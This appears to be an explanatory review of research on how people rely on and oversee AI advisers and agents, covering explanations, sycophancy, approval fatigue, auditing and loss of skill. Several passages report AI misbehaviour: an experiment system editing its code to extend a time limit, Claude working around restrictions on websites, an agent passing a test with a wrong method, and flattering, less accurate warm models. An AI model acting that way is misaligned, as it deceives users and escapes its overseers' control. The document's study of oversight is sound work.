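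The experiment also found that participants became markedly surer of themselves when they heard a recommendation that agreed with them, even though the agreement was no evidence about the patient. The recommendations were scripted to agree with each participant half the time, whatever they had chosen, and the researchers did not treat any diagnosis as correct.

Faces and names have not shown a clear effect on decisions either. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), people received advice from three AI advisers on questions about income, reoffending or dating. Giving the advisers photographs, human names and a conversational style made no significant difference to the accuracy of people's decisions. However, each group with human-like advisers had only about 30 people, and the researchers compared them with participants from their previous experiment, so they could have missed a moderate effect.

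In a much larger experiment, *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, Reani, He and Bao (2026) showed 1,256 people a financial chatbot in more and less human-like versions and measured how risky they thought it would be to follow its advice. People who saw the chatbot as more human trusted its competence and goodwill more, and overall this went with lower perceived risk. But the pattern depended on how much people knew about finance. Among those who knew little, greater trust in the chatbot's competence went with lower perceived risk, while among those who knew a lot, seeing the chatbot as more human went with higher perceived risk.

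This combination is worrying because an investment is no safer when the adviser seems human, and the people reassured by this were those least able to judge the advice. But the evidence of cause is weaker than the size of the experiment suggests. Reani and colleagues analysed how human the chatbot seemed to each person, rather than which version the person saw, because two people can react differently to the same design. Someone generally inclined to trust software may also be inclined to see it as human.

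### A conversation about a loan

Several of the Augsburg participants wanted to ask Gloria questions, which she could not answer. He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, tested whether a conversation helps people use explanations. Their 306 participants judged ten loan applications, each with 11 facts about the applicant. They decided alone, saw an AI system's recommendation, and then decided again. The recommendation was right for seven of the ten applications. A control group received no explanations, and the others had one of four interfaces:

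- **Dashboard:** tabs with five kinds of explanation, including feature importance, the smallest change that would reverse the recommendation, and a tool for testing changes to the application.
- **Basic chat:** the same five kinds of explanation in a scripted conversation, in which people chose questions from buttons and menus.
- **Evaluative chat:** the basic chat with added prompts that compared the AI's reasons with the three facts the person had named as most important.
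- **AI model chat:** a free conversation with GPT-4, which could call up the same five kinds of explanation and describe the results in its own words.

The second and third rows of the table are the measures of reliance from Schemmer and colleagues:

| | No explanation | Dashboard | Basic chat | Evaluative chat | AI model chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final decision agreed with the AI | 74% | 86% | 89% | 85% | 89% |
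| Switched to correct advice | 35% | 50% | 60% | 52% | 48% |
| Resisted wrong advice | 57% | 29% | 23% | 26% | 11% |
| Correct overall | 62% | 65% | 67% | 64% | 63% |
| Average time for the study | 22 min | 34 min | 52 min | 45 min | 62 min |

Adding explanations of any kind made the largest difference. People with the dashboard resisted wrong advice about half as often as people with no explanation. The dashboard and the basic chat offered the same explanations, so comparing them comes closest to isolating the effect of conversation. The difference between them was small and not statistically significant. Overall accuracy also did not differ significantly between the five groups, and all of them scored below the 70% they would have reached by always following the AI.

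The AI model chat produced the most over-reliance. People who used it resisted wrong advice only 11% of the time, significantly less often than people with the dashboard. Compared with the control group, they spent about 40 minutes longer on the study, or four minutes per application, and were right only one percentage point more often.

People with the AI model chat were the least likely to resist the system's mistakes, but their questionnaire answers would not have revealed this. If anything, they reported slightly less trust than people with the other interfaces, and neither general trust in the system nor belief in its competence differed significantly between any of the groups. People with the dashboard or either scripted chat found the system more understandable and predictable than the control group did, but adding conversation made no significant difference. People's ratings of the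 system's competence were much more closely related to their general readiness to trust machines (a correlation of 0.68) than to the interface they used.

The abstract nevertheless claims that the conversational interface can bring "a better understanding of the AI system among users and higher user trust". The results do not support this. The researchers compared self-reported understanding across three groups (the dashboard and the two scripted chats) and found no significant differences.

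They also used a more objective measure, comparing the three facts people named as most important to their decisions with the facts that had most influenced the AI. People with the AI model chat did significantly worse on this measure than those with any other interface. The measure is imperfect, since someone can understand the AI's reasons and still prefer their own. But these people agreed with 89% of the AI's recommendations, so many of them apparently reached the same conclusions as the AI for different reasons.

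The AI model chat results call for some caution because He and colleagues added that group as a follow-up, outside their preregistered plan, and its participants may have differed from the rest. The free conversation also changed which explanations people looked at. They opened charts of how one fact affects applicants in general about 4 times on average, compared with 14 in the scripted chats, and used several other kinds more. The extra over-reliance could come from the fluent wording, the different mix of information or both.

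### The illusion of explanatory depth

He and colleagues suggest that people relied on the AI too much because of an "illusion of explanatory depth", which the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described in 2002. People often rate their understanding of a zip or a flush toilet highly, then lower the rating after trying to write out how it works. Similarly, someone who has looked through several charts about a loan may feel they know how the AI system decides, and so question its advice less. A fluent AI model could strengthen that feeling by making each answer sound complete.

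Some of the results fit this account. People who reported better understanding and found the explanations more useful tended to agree with the AI more and resist its wrong advice less. The AI model chat also had the worst score on the objective measure, but people rated its explanations as no less useful than the others.

But the experiment didn't measure the illusion, and other factors could also explain the results. The explanations mostly gave reasons for the AI's recommendation, and a one-sided argument can persuade even people who don't overestimate their understanding. Some participants may have stopped arguing after an hour of typing questions. People who readily trust machines may also give higher ratings on every question and follow more advice, however much they think they understand.

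Researchers could test the proposed explanation directly by asking participants to rate their understanding, predict the AI's decisions on some new applications, and then rate their understanding again. If the ratings fell most among people who had accepted the most bad advice, the explanation would look much stronger.

The evaluative chat, which borrowed from Tim Miller's evaluative AI, was meant to make people think harder. It did not significantly improve trust or reliance compared with the basic chat. This is a weak test of Miller's idea, because participants still saw the AI's recommendation, which he wanted to remove.

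### Explanations that admit a weakness

If explanations persuade people by making a system look well founded, explanations that point out where the system could be wrong might help. Mehrotra, Centeio Jorge and colleagues (2024), in *Integrity-based Explanations for Fostering Appropriate Trust in AI Agents*, tried this with 160 people who estimated the calories in photographs of dishes from around the world. In each of 15 rounds, participants picked an answer, saw an AI assistant's answer and explanation, and said whether they thought the assistant was better at the task than they were. They then chose whose answer to use, learned the correct one and adjusted a trust meter that ran from 0 to 100. The assistant was right in 11 rounds.

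A baseline explanation gave the source of the data, the estimated calories and the answer. The other three opened with a statement of principle and added more detail:

- **Honesty:** how confident the assistant was and what that level of confidence meant.
- **Transparency:** how it had reached its answer, with a picture of a similar dish.
- **Fairness:** where bias might have affected the answer. For one curry, the explanation warned that the people who had labelled the ingredients were all from Western populations and that none was a chef.

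Mehrotra and colleagues counted trust as appropriate when a participant thought that the better estimator in that round was better and also chose it. The last column here adds the cases in which people chose well despite having said that they trusted the other estimator more:

| Explanation | Appropriate trust | All choices that turned out well |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 41.8% | 74.5% |
| Honesty | 43.3% | 71.8% |
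| Transparency | 41.0% | 71.2% |
| Fairness | 55.2% | 77.0% |

Only the fairness explanation significantly increased appropriate trust, from 41.8% to 55.2%. The gain is smaller than those figures suggest, because the share of choices that turned out well rose by only 2.5 percentage points over the baseline. Most of the improvement came from people whose choices now matched their stated beliefs. That has some value, since a person who chooses well without believing in the choice may not do so next time.

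The honesty explanation, by contrast, produced the highest readings on the trust meter without making trust significantly more appropriate. In the researchers' statistical model, people who received it trusted the assistant about 3 points more than the baseline group after a correct answer, and about 8 points more after a wrong one. They may have taken the warning about uncertainty seriously and been less surprised by a mistake, or they may have more easily forgiven an assistant that began by declaring how important honesty is.

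The study cannot fully separate the effect of stating a principle from the effect of the information that came with it. The baseline explanations averaged 55 words, while the others averaged about 125 to 130 and included extra details about ingredients and confidence. But all three longer explanations opened with a principle, and only one made trust more appropriate. This suggests that stating a principle did little and that the specific warnings about bias were more useful. An experiment could test this by giving people the same warnings without the opening sentence.

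Specific information can also reassure people who never use it. For *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) watched 20 university students look up a cooking ingredient and plan a day out with Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's web browser. Copilot's citations made its answers seem more trustworthy, but participants felt little need to check them. When they did check facts, they often went to the same sources Copilot had used. A citation is more useful than a friendly face because people can check it, but if nobody opens the link, it may affect trust in much the same way.

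### When a warmer tone changes the answer

In the voice experiment, the researchers wrote the system's words themselves, so they could make it sound more human without changing what it said. In most current products, an AI model writes the words, and training it to sound friendlier can change the content.

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite them in a warmer style, instructing it to keep the meaning and the facts. They then trained five AI models on the rewritten replies and tested them on general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medical questions. The warmer models gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often than the original models, and 8.6 points more often on the medical questions.

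The difference grew when people seemed vulnerable. If they also expressed sadness, the warm models' error rate was 11.9 percentage points higher than the originals'. If they stated a false belief, such as that the capital of France is London, the difference was 11 points. The Oxford Internet Institute's summary of the study (2026), published under the same title, gives the example of asking whether coughing can stop a heart attack. Most models label this a hoax, but a warm model described coughing as "an interesting response when someone is experiencing a heart attack".

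Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style, to check whether the problem came from training on warmth or from any further training. The cold models did about as well as the originals or better. Instructing a model to be warm, without retraining it, had an effect similar to warmth training, but weaker and less consistent. Scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics hardly changed for four of the five models, so a developer who relied on those tests would probably miss the problem.

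All five models are now old, and newer training methods may be better at making a model warmer without making it less accurate. The researchers suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists, though they have not tested this. They measured only what the models wrote, so the study does not show how many of the extra errors people would have believed.

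Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* reports on a study in *Science* that found AI models were 49% more likely than people to affirm the view of someone asking for advice. Participants preferred the flattering models even when the advice was bad, and came away more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise. A company that adjusted its assistant to raise user ratings could therefore make it worse at disagreeing. A loan officer who tells such an assistant that she has decided to refuse an applicant may get a friendly explanation of why she is right instead of being told that the applicant's missed payment was the card company's mistake.

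## What does a person need in order to oversee AI that acts for them?

A loan officer whose AI assistant flatters her still has only one decision to make, but an AI agent that books a trip to Lisbon makes a series of choices, most of which depend on earlier ones. If it misreads the conference programme and mistakes the second day for the first, it will book a flight for the wrong day, then a hotel and taxi to match. Each booking is consistent with the one before, so the traveller will notice the mistake only if she compares the flight with the programme.

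Small error rates also add up over a series of choices. If an agent makes 20 choices per trip and gets each one right 98% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that it makes no mistake is 0.98^20, or about 67%. It would therefore get something wrong on about a third of its trips, even though the same accuracy would be excellent in a system that advises on loans.

### Handing over judgement as well as work

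In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) trace the difficulty of oversight to what people delegate. Someone who gives an agent a goal hands over both the work and the choice of how to do it. The agent turns the goal into a plan and the plan into actions, and it can go wrong at either stage. Passi and Singh call this the goal-plan-execution gap.

Researchers studied a computational biology laboratory that tests coding agents, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, on ordinary research tasks. They argue that an overseer must know what the agent can do and how it tends to fail, observe what it is doing, control what it may do, and intervene in time. Intervening depends on the other three, but developers mostly provide buttons for intervening and much less help with understanding the agent and observing its work. The fieldwork covers a few cases in detail, so it is good evidence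 of how oversight can fail but not of how often it does.

A person can oversee an AI agent in seven ways. Before the agent starts, they can set limits or edit its plan. While it works, they can approve steps, watch it or stop it. Afterwards, they can undo what it did or audit how it did it. The five levels of autonomy that Feng and colleagues proposed differ partly in which of these options the user has.

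### Setting limits

To set a sensible limit, a person has to see which accounts, files and money the agent can reach and what it will do without asking. They also need to know whether anything would enforce the limit if the agent didn't comply. In 2024 the company Sakana AI was testing a system that ran scientific experiments under a time limit. Passi and Singh recount that when experiments ran over, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. A payment card that declines anything above $1,400 is therefore safer than an instruction to spend no more than that.

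Instructions can also give too little or too much detail. The biologists argued about how much of the scientific method to include in an agent's prompt. With a short prompt, the agent made its own assumptions, some of them wrong. A long one could "smuggle a solution", as the project's supervisor put it, by doing the hard part of the task for the agent. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with the short prompt, but the long one cost more to run.

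In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, many people who planned a holiday with an agent wanted to choose the flights themselves. Their preferences about stops, departure times and frequent-flyer miles depended on one another, and they found these hard to write down as rules. Writing out every preference could take as long as booking the flight.

### Editing the plan

A plan lets a person object before the agent acts. To be useful, it has to show the details the agent will use and the action each step will lead to. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested how well people use this chance to step in. Its 248 participants used an agent for six everyday tasks in a simulated environment. The agent wrote a plan and then carried it out one step at a time. About half the participants could edit the plan, and about half could check each action and correct or replace it. This made four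 groups, who could do both, only one or neither.

Three of the agent's plans were sound, and three had flaws. The table shows how often the task ended correctly:

| Task | Agent's plan | No involvement | Edited plan only | Checked steps only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency twice | Flawed | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Pay a credit card bill | Flawed | 78% | 66% | 72% | 75% |
| Book a television repair | Flawed | 44% | 36% | 42% | 52% |
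| Set and change alarms | Sound | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Book return flights | Sound | 98% | 92% | 91% | 90% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Sound | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
| Average | | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

The averages do not differ significantly. Editing helped with the currency task, where the agent had put two transactions into one step but could perform only one action per step. People could fix this by splitting the step, though few did. Editing made all three plans that were already sound worse, and in the alarm task it also significantly reduced the share of correct results.

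Plan quality mattered a great deal. The agent reached a correct result 1.8% of the time with the worst plans, 59% with middling ones and about 67% with perfect ones. Checking a plan therefore has limits. Even with a perfect plan, the agent failed about a third of the time, usually because it filled in a detail wrongly or failed to produce a valid action.

People found flawed plans hard to recognise. In the two groups that could not edit the plan for the television repair, 90% and 97% of participants trusted it. He and colleagues attribute this to the plans' tidy, logical layout, which made them look plausible. One participant wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)."

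However, their measure of calibrated trust in a plan counts trust as justified only if the plan is perfect, although the question was whether carrying it out could produce a correct result. The credit card plan was flawed, but the agent working alone still paid the bill correctly 78% of the time, so trusting the plan was not foolish. The Japan plan was perfect, so the 81% who trusted it in the group with no involvement counted as well calibrated, yet 94% of their trips came out wrong.

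A second measure, which avoids this problem, is how often people trusted the final result when it was correct and distrusted it when it was not. They judged correctly about 65% of the time, with no significant difference between the groups. Involvement also did not significantly change general trust in the assistant. People who readily trust machines trusted the assistant more, but they were slightly worse at judging its results (a correlation of −0.17).

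The agent used GPT-3.5, which is far weaker than current models, so these success rates are a poor guide to today's agents. Plausible mistakes may well still be hard to spot, though. Passi and Singh argue that reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones, because people who rarely see a failure stop looking for one.

### Approving each step

An approval request should show exactly what the agent is about to do, what will change as a result and where the details came from. In the Japan task, the agent often chose an itinerary that broke the user's instructions. Letting people check each step raised the success rate from around 5% to over 20%, but more than three-quarters of them still ended up with the wrong trip.

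He and colleagues conclude that involving people in the steps helps more consistently than involving them in the plan. The evidence is thin, because the Japan task was the only one where checking steps significantly improved the result. Participants also could not go back and add a step if they noticed halfway through that the second currency transaction was missing, a design fault that other developers could easily repeat.

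People who edited plans also reported more mental demand, time pressure and frustration, and those who checked steps reported more effort. Both groups were less confident about the stage they had worked on. This may have been an improvement, since the assistant got only about half the tasks right.

Approval fails most often because people stop reading the requests. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) calls this approval fatigue. If the traveller checks each of the agent's 20 choices and catches 80% of the errors, the share of trips without a mistake rises from 67% to 92%. If fatigue later means she catches only 20%, the share falls to 72%, although she still approves every step and the record looks the same.

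Mitchell and colleagues therefore suggest asking for approval only where a decision needs human judgement, and having software check whatever it can. They also suggest letting the agent finish a unit of work and then showing all the changes together. If the traveller saw the flight, hotel and conference dates on one screen before she paid, she could see that they didn't match. The mistake would be harder to spot across three separate requests.

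### Watching and stopping

A person watching an agent work needs a display they can follow in real time. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, 31 people who had never used an AI agent tried two from 2025, OpenAI's Operator and Manus. Manus showed a running log that moved too fast for people to follow, and the important steps were hard to find because all the text looked alike. One participant could not tell whether "clicking element" was normal or a sign that something had gone wrong.

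Operator displayed less, but it sometimes froze without an error message. Fourteen participants had at least one such operational error with one of the agents, and many of those using Operator did not realise anything had failed. Some blamed themselves or the website. Participants still rated most combinations of agent and task as good or excellent to use, so a high usability score does not show that people can supervise a product.

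A better display would show the few things that reveal whether the work still makes sense. To check an analysis of how flies walk, for example, the lead researcher in the biology laboratory plotted the positions of the two front legs over time. A walking fly moves them alternately, so if the two lines rose and fell together, something had gone wrong earlier in the analysis.

The same analysis describes an error that such a check can miss. The programming language Python counts from zero, while MATLAB counts from one. An agent that moves data between them without correcting for this can attach every label to the wrong video frame, and the plot will still look reasonable. The laboratory examined its agents' work after each run rather than continuously, so the example shows what a live display could contain, but not whether people would notice a problem in time.

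To stop an agent safely, a person has to know what it has already done, what it is doing now and what will be left half-finished. Otherwise, a traveller may stop it after it has paid for the flight but before it has reserved a room. One participant wanted "a pause button if it's going off the rails", and others were afraid to message Manus while it was working in case they derailed it. A developer could help by stating beside the stop button what will happen to the work so far.

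### Undoing what the agent did

Before someone relies on an undo button, the interface should show which actions it can reverse, until when and at what price, and what else depends on those actions. If the traveller cancels the flight, she may still have a hotel booked for the wrong nights and a colleague expecting to meet her at the airport.

A person can undo an agent's mistake, such as an unwanted calendar appointment, only if they notice it and it can be reversed. The risks Mitchell and colleagues list include agents silently deleting files, making unauthorised payments and exposing private data. A user may not notice that a file is missing until the backup has expired, and exposed data can't be made private again. An agent could reduce the risk by leaving irreversible actions until last. When booking a trip, for example, it could hold a refundable room before buying a non-refundable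 flight.

### Auditing afterwards

An audit should show both the agent's result and how the agent reached it. The biology laboratory asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged those figures across the group. Its answer was close enough to pass the laboratory's automatic test, but when the researchers examined its work, they found that it had used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the lead researcher called the answer "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

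The method matters more in science than in booking a trip, because other scientists have to be able to trust and repeat it. But it can matter to the traveller too. An agent might check a single airline and report its fare as the cheapest. Even if the fare happened to be the cheapest, she would have good reason not to rely on the agent for her next trip.

Audits often fail because there is too much to read. Passi and Singh describe a test in which a team of five agents had to find which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words. At 240 words a minute, reading them would take half an hour, probably longer than answering the question with a map and a list of presidents.

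Asking the agent to summarise its own work is quicker, but a language model's account can be incomplete or wrong. Passi and Singh prefer to let users click on part of a result to see the steps behind it. The traveller could click on "cheapest fare" and see a list of the airlines the agent had searched. This works only if the list comes from a record of the searches rather than the agent's description of them.

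### Asking why it did one thing and not another

An overseer may also want to ask the agent why it did one thing instead of another. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) presents a way to answer such questions.

BDI stands for belief, desire and intention. Developers of BDI agents write out the agent's goals, the ways to reach each goal and the conditions for choosing between them. One of Winikoff's examples is an agent that picks up its own staff card so that it can get coffee from a kitchen. A full explanation of why it took that card has six parts:

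- It wanted kitchen coffee.
- It had its own card.
- A staff card was available.
- Ann, a colleague with a coffee machine, was not in her office.
- It preferred its own card to borrowing one.
- It preferred kitchen coffee to coffee from a shop.

To explain why an AI system chose one option instead of another, the method removes every reason that applies equally to both. If someone asks why the system took its own card instead of a colleague's, only two parts of the explanation remain, that it had its own card and that it preferred to use it. In tests on 1,000 randomly generated sets of goals, these contrastive explanations stayed short even as the full ones grew.

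Winikoff then gave people a full explanation, a contrastive explanation or no explanation for the actions of a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone. In the 104 responses analysed, contrastive explanations produced more trust than full ones, with medians of 3.5 against 3.0 out of 5 for the robot and 3.67 against 3.17 for the drone. Trust with no explanation fell between the two and did not differ significantly from either. In two of the six scenarios, people who received no explanation were significantly more confident that the system had acted correctly than people who received a full one.

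The study did not test whether either kind of explanation helps people notice a wrong action, as an overseer must. It does suggest that the user should name the alternative. In one scenario, the contrastive explanation compared flipping a pancake with a spatula to tossing it in the air. Participants preferred the full explanation, and they may never have considered tossing the pancake. The traveller might ask, "Why through Madrid instead of direct?" A BDI agent could answer from the rules it had used to choose. An agent built on a language model has no such list of rules, so its answer would need checking against the record.

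### Does oversight wear people out?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that better interfaces will not be enough, because using agents weakens the abilities that oversight requires. Someone who rarely does a task may lose the skill to judge it. The user also has to pursue their own goal while approving actions, checking facts and anticipating harm, all at the agent's pace.

They also warn of a possible feedback loop. Developers often use people's approval to train and evaluate AI systems. If tired users approve any plan that reads smoothly, training may favour smooth, simplified plans, which give the next user even less reason to look closely. The mechanism is plausible, but they do not demonstrate it in a working product. Passi co-wrote both this paper and *The Oversight Fallacy*, so neither provides independent support for the other.

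Mitchell and colleagues propose changes to working practices as well as to the interface. Users could write down their own decision before seeing the agent's. Employers could schedule breaks, rotate staff and make sure that reviewers don't benefit from approving the work. They could also plant known errors to check whether reviewers are still paying attention. In the Utah pilot, for example, a clinic could add a few deliberately wrong prescriptions to the weekly sample. A doctor who missed most of them would need a rest or more training, however many real prescriptions she had approved. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, which an employer could misuse to judge staff performance.

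One possible objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. One reply is that a search engine returns something to read, while an agent takes actions that people have to authorise as they happen. This difference is real, but it doesn't show that people can't learn to supervise agents.

### What experienced users do

Anthropic's data on Claude Code suggest that people change how they oversee an agent as they gain experience. By default, users must approve each action, according to *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and the most experienced users in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic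 concludes that they stop reviewing each action and step in when they need to.

If that is right, people can stop approving each action and still oversee the agent. A programmer who lets the agent work and stops it when a test fails may supervise it better than one who presses "yes" fifty times. The agent also pauses to ask for clarification, so the user doesn't have to spot every problem. That works only when the agent can detect when it is uncertain, and the agents in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* often repeated themselves without making progress instead.

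The figures measure how often people interrupt, though, not how many mistakes they catch or miss. People who no longer approve actions in advance can prevent a bad one only by interrupting, so interruptions might rise even if people paid less attention. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they set harder tasks. Planting the same errors in the AI's work for new and experienced users would show which group supervises better.

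Overseeing agents may also become harder as they work for longer. Claude Code's longest uninterrupted stretches of work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months. According to the summary *Anthropic Measures AI Agent Autonomy in Real-World Use* (2026), Anthropic wants policymakers to ensure that people can intervene, without imposing rigid controls. Anthropic sells the agent and benefits from light regulation, but requiring approval of every action by law could well produce the fatigue that Mitchell and colleagues describe.

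### Who has to make oversight possible?

If the user can't supervise an agent properly, naming them as its supervisor mainly decides who gets blamed. Passi and Singh use Madeleine Clare Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed for failures that others helped cause. They want developers to provide usable controls and records. Organisations that adopt agents should give reviewers time, training and the authority to stop the work, and should secure access to the logs before anything goes wrong.

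This advice suits a hospital or laboratory better than it suits the traveller, who has no employer to train her or provide a second reviewer. She depends on the company that built the agent and on whatever protection her bank and the airline offer.

Some developers are also trying to make models easier to control. On 14 September 2026, Microsoft published a 37-page draft code of conduct that it wants to guide its models from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). The code covers the company's in-house models (Gibson, 2026, *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*). The draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. It requires models to accept being shut down and to fail a task rather than work around a rule (THE Journal, 2026, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*).

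The rule addresses a real problem. Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, mostly by working around a restriction instead of stopping. But Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training at the time of publication, so nobody could say how reliably a model would follow it.

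An agent that did follow the rule would book nothing if every flight cost more than $1,400. The traveller could then raise the limit or change her dates, provided the agent told her that every flight was over budget.

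## What happens to people's skills when AI does the work?

Many people who oversee an AI system need the skill it is using, unlike the traveller, who can raise her spending limit without knowing how to find a cheap fare. A doctor who checks an AI system's acne prescriptions has to know how to treat acne. She learned that by treating patients, which the system now does. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983. Researchers have since begun to test whether it applies to AI, mostly by giving people an AI assistant, taking it away and measuring what they can do alone.

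### The hardest work and the least practice

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is mainly about industrial plant operators. Engineers who consider operators unreliable automate everything they can, which leaves operators with the tasks nobody knew how to automate. Operators also have to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

Taking over from an automated system requires practice. Experienced operators can change a setting with few adjustments, and the process moves smoothly to its new level. Novices overshoot, correct and overshoot again. Because physical skills fade without use, an expert who has spent years watching a screen may perform like a novice when taking over. Operators usually take over when something has gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual.

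Knowledge fades too, and Bainbridge argued that people build it only by using it and seeing the results. She reported a worry that automated plants depended on supervisors who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have that experience. The most reliable systems might need the most spending on training, because their operators would rarely have to step in.

She suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator. She also saw a problem with computers that only give advice, because an operator who follows the advice gets "no practice in being 'intelligent'".

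### Measuring amplification and delegation

*Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (Di Santi and Florida, 2026) proposes a way to detect such a loss of skill. In cognitive amplification, a person and an AI system perform better together than either would alone, and the person's own ability holds steady or improves. In cognitive delegation, the person gradually leaves the reasoning to the AI. This can happen even when the person makes every decision, if they copy the AI's answers.

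The framework starts from three scores on the same kind of task: the person alone (Q_H), the AI alone (Q_A) and the two together (Q_HA). It has four measures:

- **Cognitive Amplification Index:** CAI* = (Q_HA − max(Q_H, Q_A)) / max(Q_H, Q_A). A positive value means synergy.
- **Dependency Ratio:** D = Q_A / Q_HA. A high value is meant to show that the AI dominates.
- **Human Reliance Index:** HRI = 1 − D. Despite its name, it is meant to show how much the person contributes.
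- **Human Cognitive Drift Rate:** HCDR = (Q_H(t₂) − Q_H(t₁)) / (t₂ − t₁). This is the change in the person's unaided score per unit of time.

The paper's example is an engineer who diagnoses faults. The scores in the first column below come from the paper, and those for a year later are invented:

| | At the start | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer alone | 70% | 62% |
| AI alone | 80% | 80% |
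| Engineer with AI | 92% | 94% |
| CAI* | 0.15 | 0.175 |
| D | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| HRI | 0.13 | 0.15 |

The drift rate is (0.62 − 0.70) / 1, or a loss of 8 percentage points a year. The engineer may have become better at working with the software while forgetting how to diagnose faults without it. An employer who tracked only joint results, or who used the first three measures, would see an improvement.

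The drift rate is the useful part of the framework. The Dependency Ratio can be misleading because it doesn't measure how much anyone depends on the AI. Suppose an engineer scores 90% alone and ignores an AI system that scores 80%. The ratio is then 0.80 / 0.90, or 0.89, which the paper's rough guide labels "AI-dominated". The drift rate can also mislead, because scores can fall for reasons unrelated to AI, such as a harder test. To rule these out, an employer would need to compare people who use the system with similar people who don't.

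Di Santi and Florida tested their measures only on simulated workers, and assumed that these workers learned about 48 times faster alone than with AI. The simulation can therefore show how the measures behave, but not whether AI weakens anyone's skills.

### An assistant that gives answers and one that gives hints

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in 2025) reports one of the largest experiments with people on this question. Nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey took part in four 90-minute mathematics sessions. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised, and then they took an exam on similar problems without help.

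The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three conditions for the practice period. One group had only books and notes. Another had GPT Base, a chat assistant much like ChatGPT. The last had GPT Tutor, which used the same model but had the teachers' solutions and instructions to give hints without revealing the answer. The scores here add the estimated effects to the average for students without AI:

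| | Practice | Exam without help |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 28% | 32% |
| GPT Base | 42% | 27% |
| GPT Tutor | 65% | 32% |

GPT Base improved practice scores by 48% but lowered exam scores by 17%. GPT Tutor improved practice scores by 127% and had no detectable effect on exam scores.

The working-paper version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, reports that the most common message to GPT Base was "What is the answer?" GPT Base answered correctly only 51% of the time, but its errors do not seem to explain why students learned less. Students did not do significantly worse on an exam question when GPT Base had tended to get the logic of the matching practice problem wrong. The researchers conclude that students learned less mainly because they used the assistant as a "crutch". If so, a more accurate model would not solve the problem, and students might copy from it even more readily.

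GPT Tutor differed from GPT Base in both its hints and its access to correct solutions, so the experiment can't show which difference prevented the loss in learning. Students with GPT Tutor had much better practice scores than those with a textbook but learned no more. They still believed they had done better on the exam. Students with GPT Base did not notice that they had learned less.

### Programmers learning something new

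Professionals also learn on the job. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers who knew Python but had never used Trio, a library for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks. Half could use an AI assistant capable of writing the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

The programmers who used AI scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz (p = 0.01). They were not significantly faster on average, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes composing questions. The gap was largest in debugging, a skill people need when code written by AI doesn't work. Programmers without AI ran into more errors and fixed them themselves, which probably helped them learn.

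Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and found six ways of using the assistant:

| How people used AI | People | Quiz score | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
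| Started with questions, then had it write everything | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so those who asked for explanations may have been keener to learn. Still, the people in the last row sent between 5 and 15 requests and learned the least. Frequent interaction with an assistant doesn't guarantee that someone is thinking about the problem.

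*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) found a similar loss among 55 students. Those who had used AI scored 0.41 on a quiz about the session's content, compared with 0.53 for the others. When the students took the quiz again later, 41% of the AI group could not recall a single line of the code they had submitted, compared with 4% of the rest. But the AI group had spent only about half as long on one task (5.9 minutes against 11.4), which may partly explain why they remembered less.

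### When AI helps people learn

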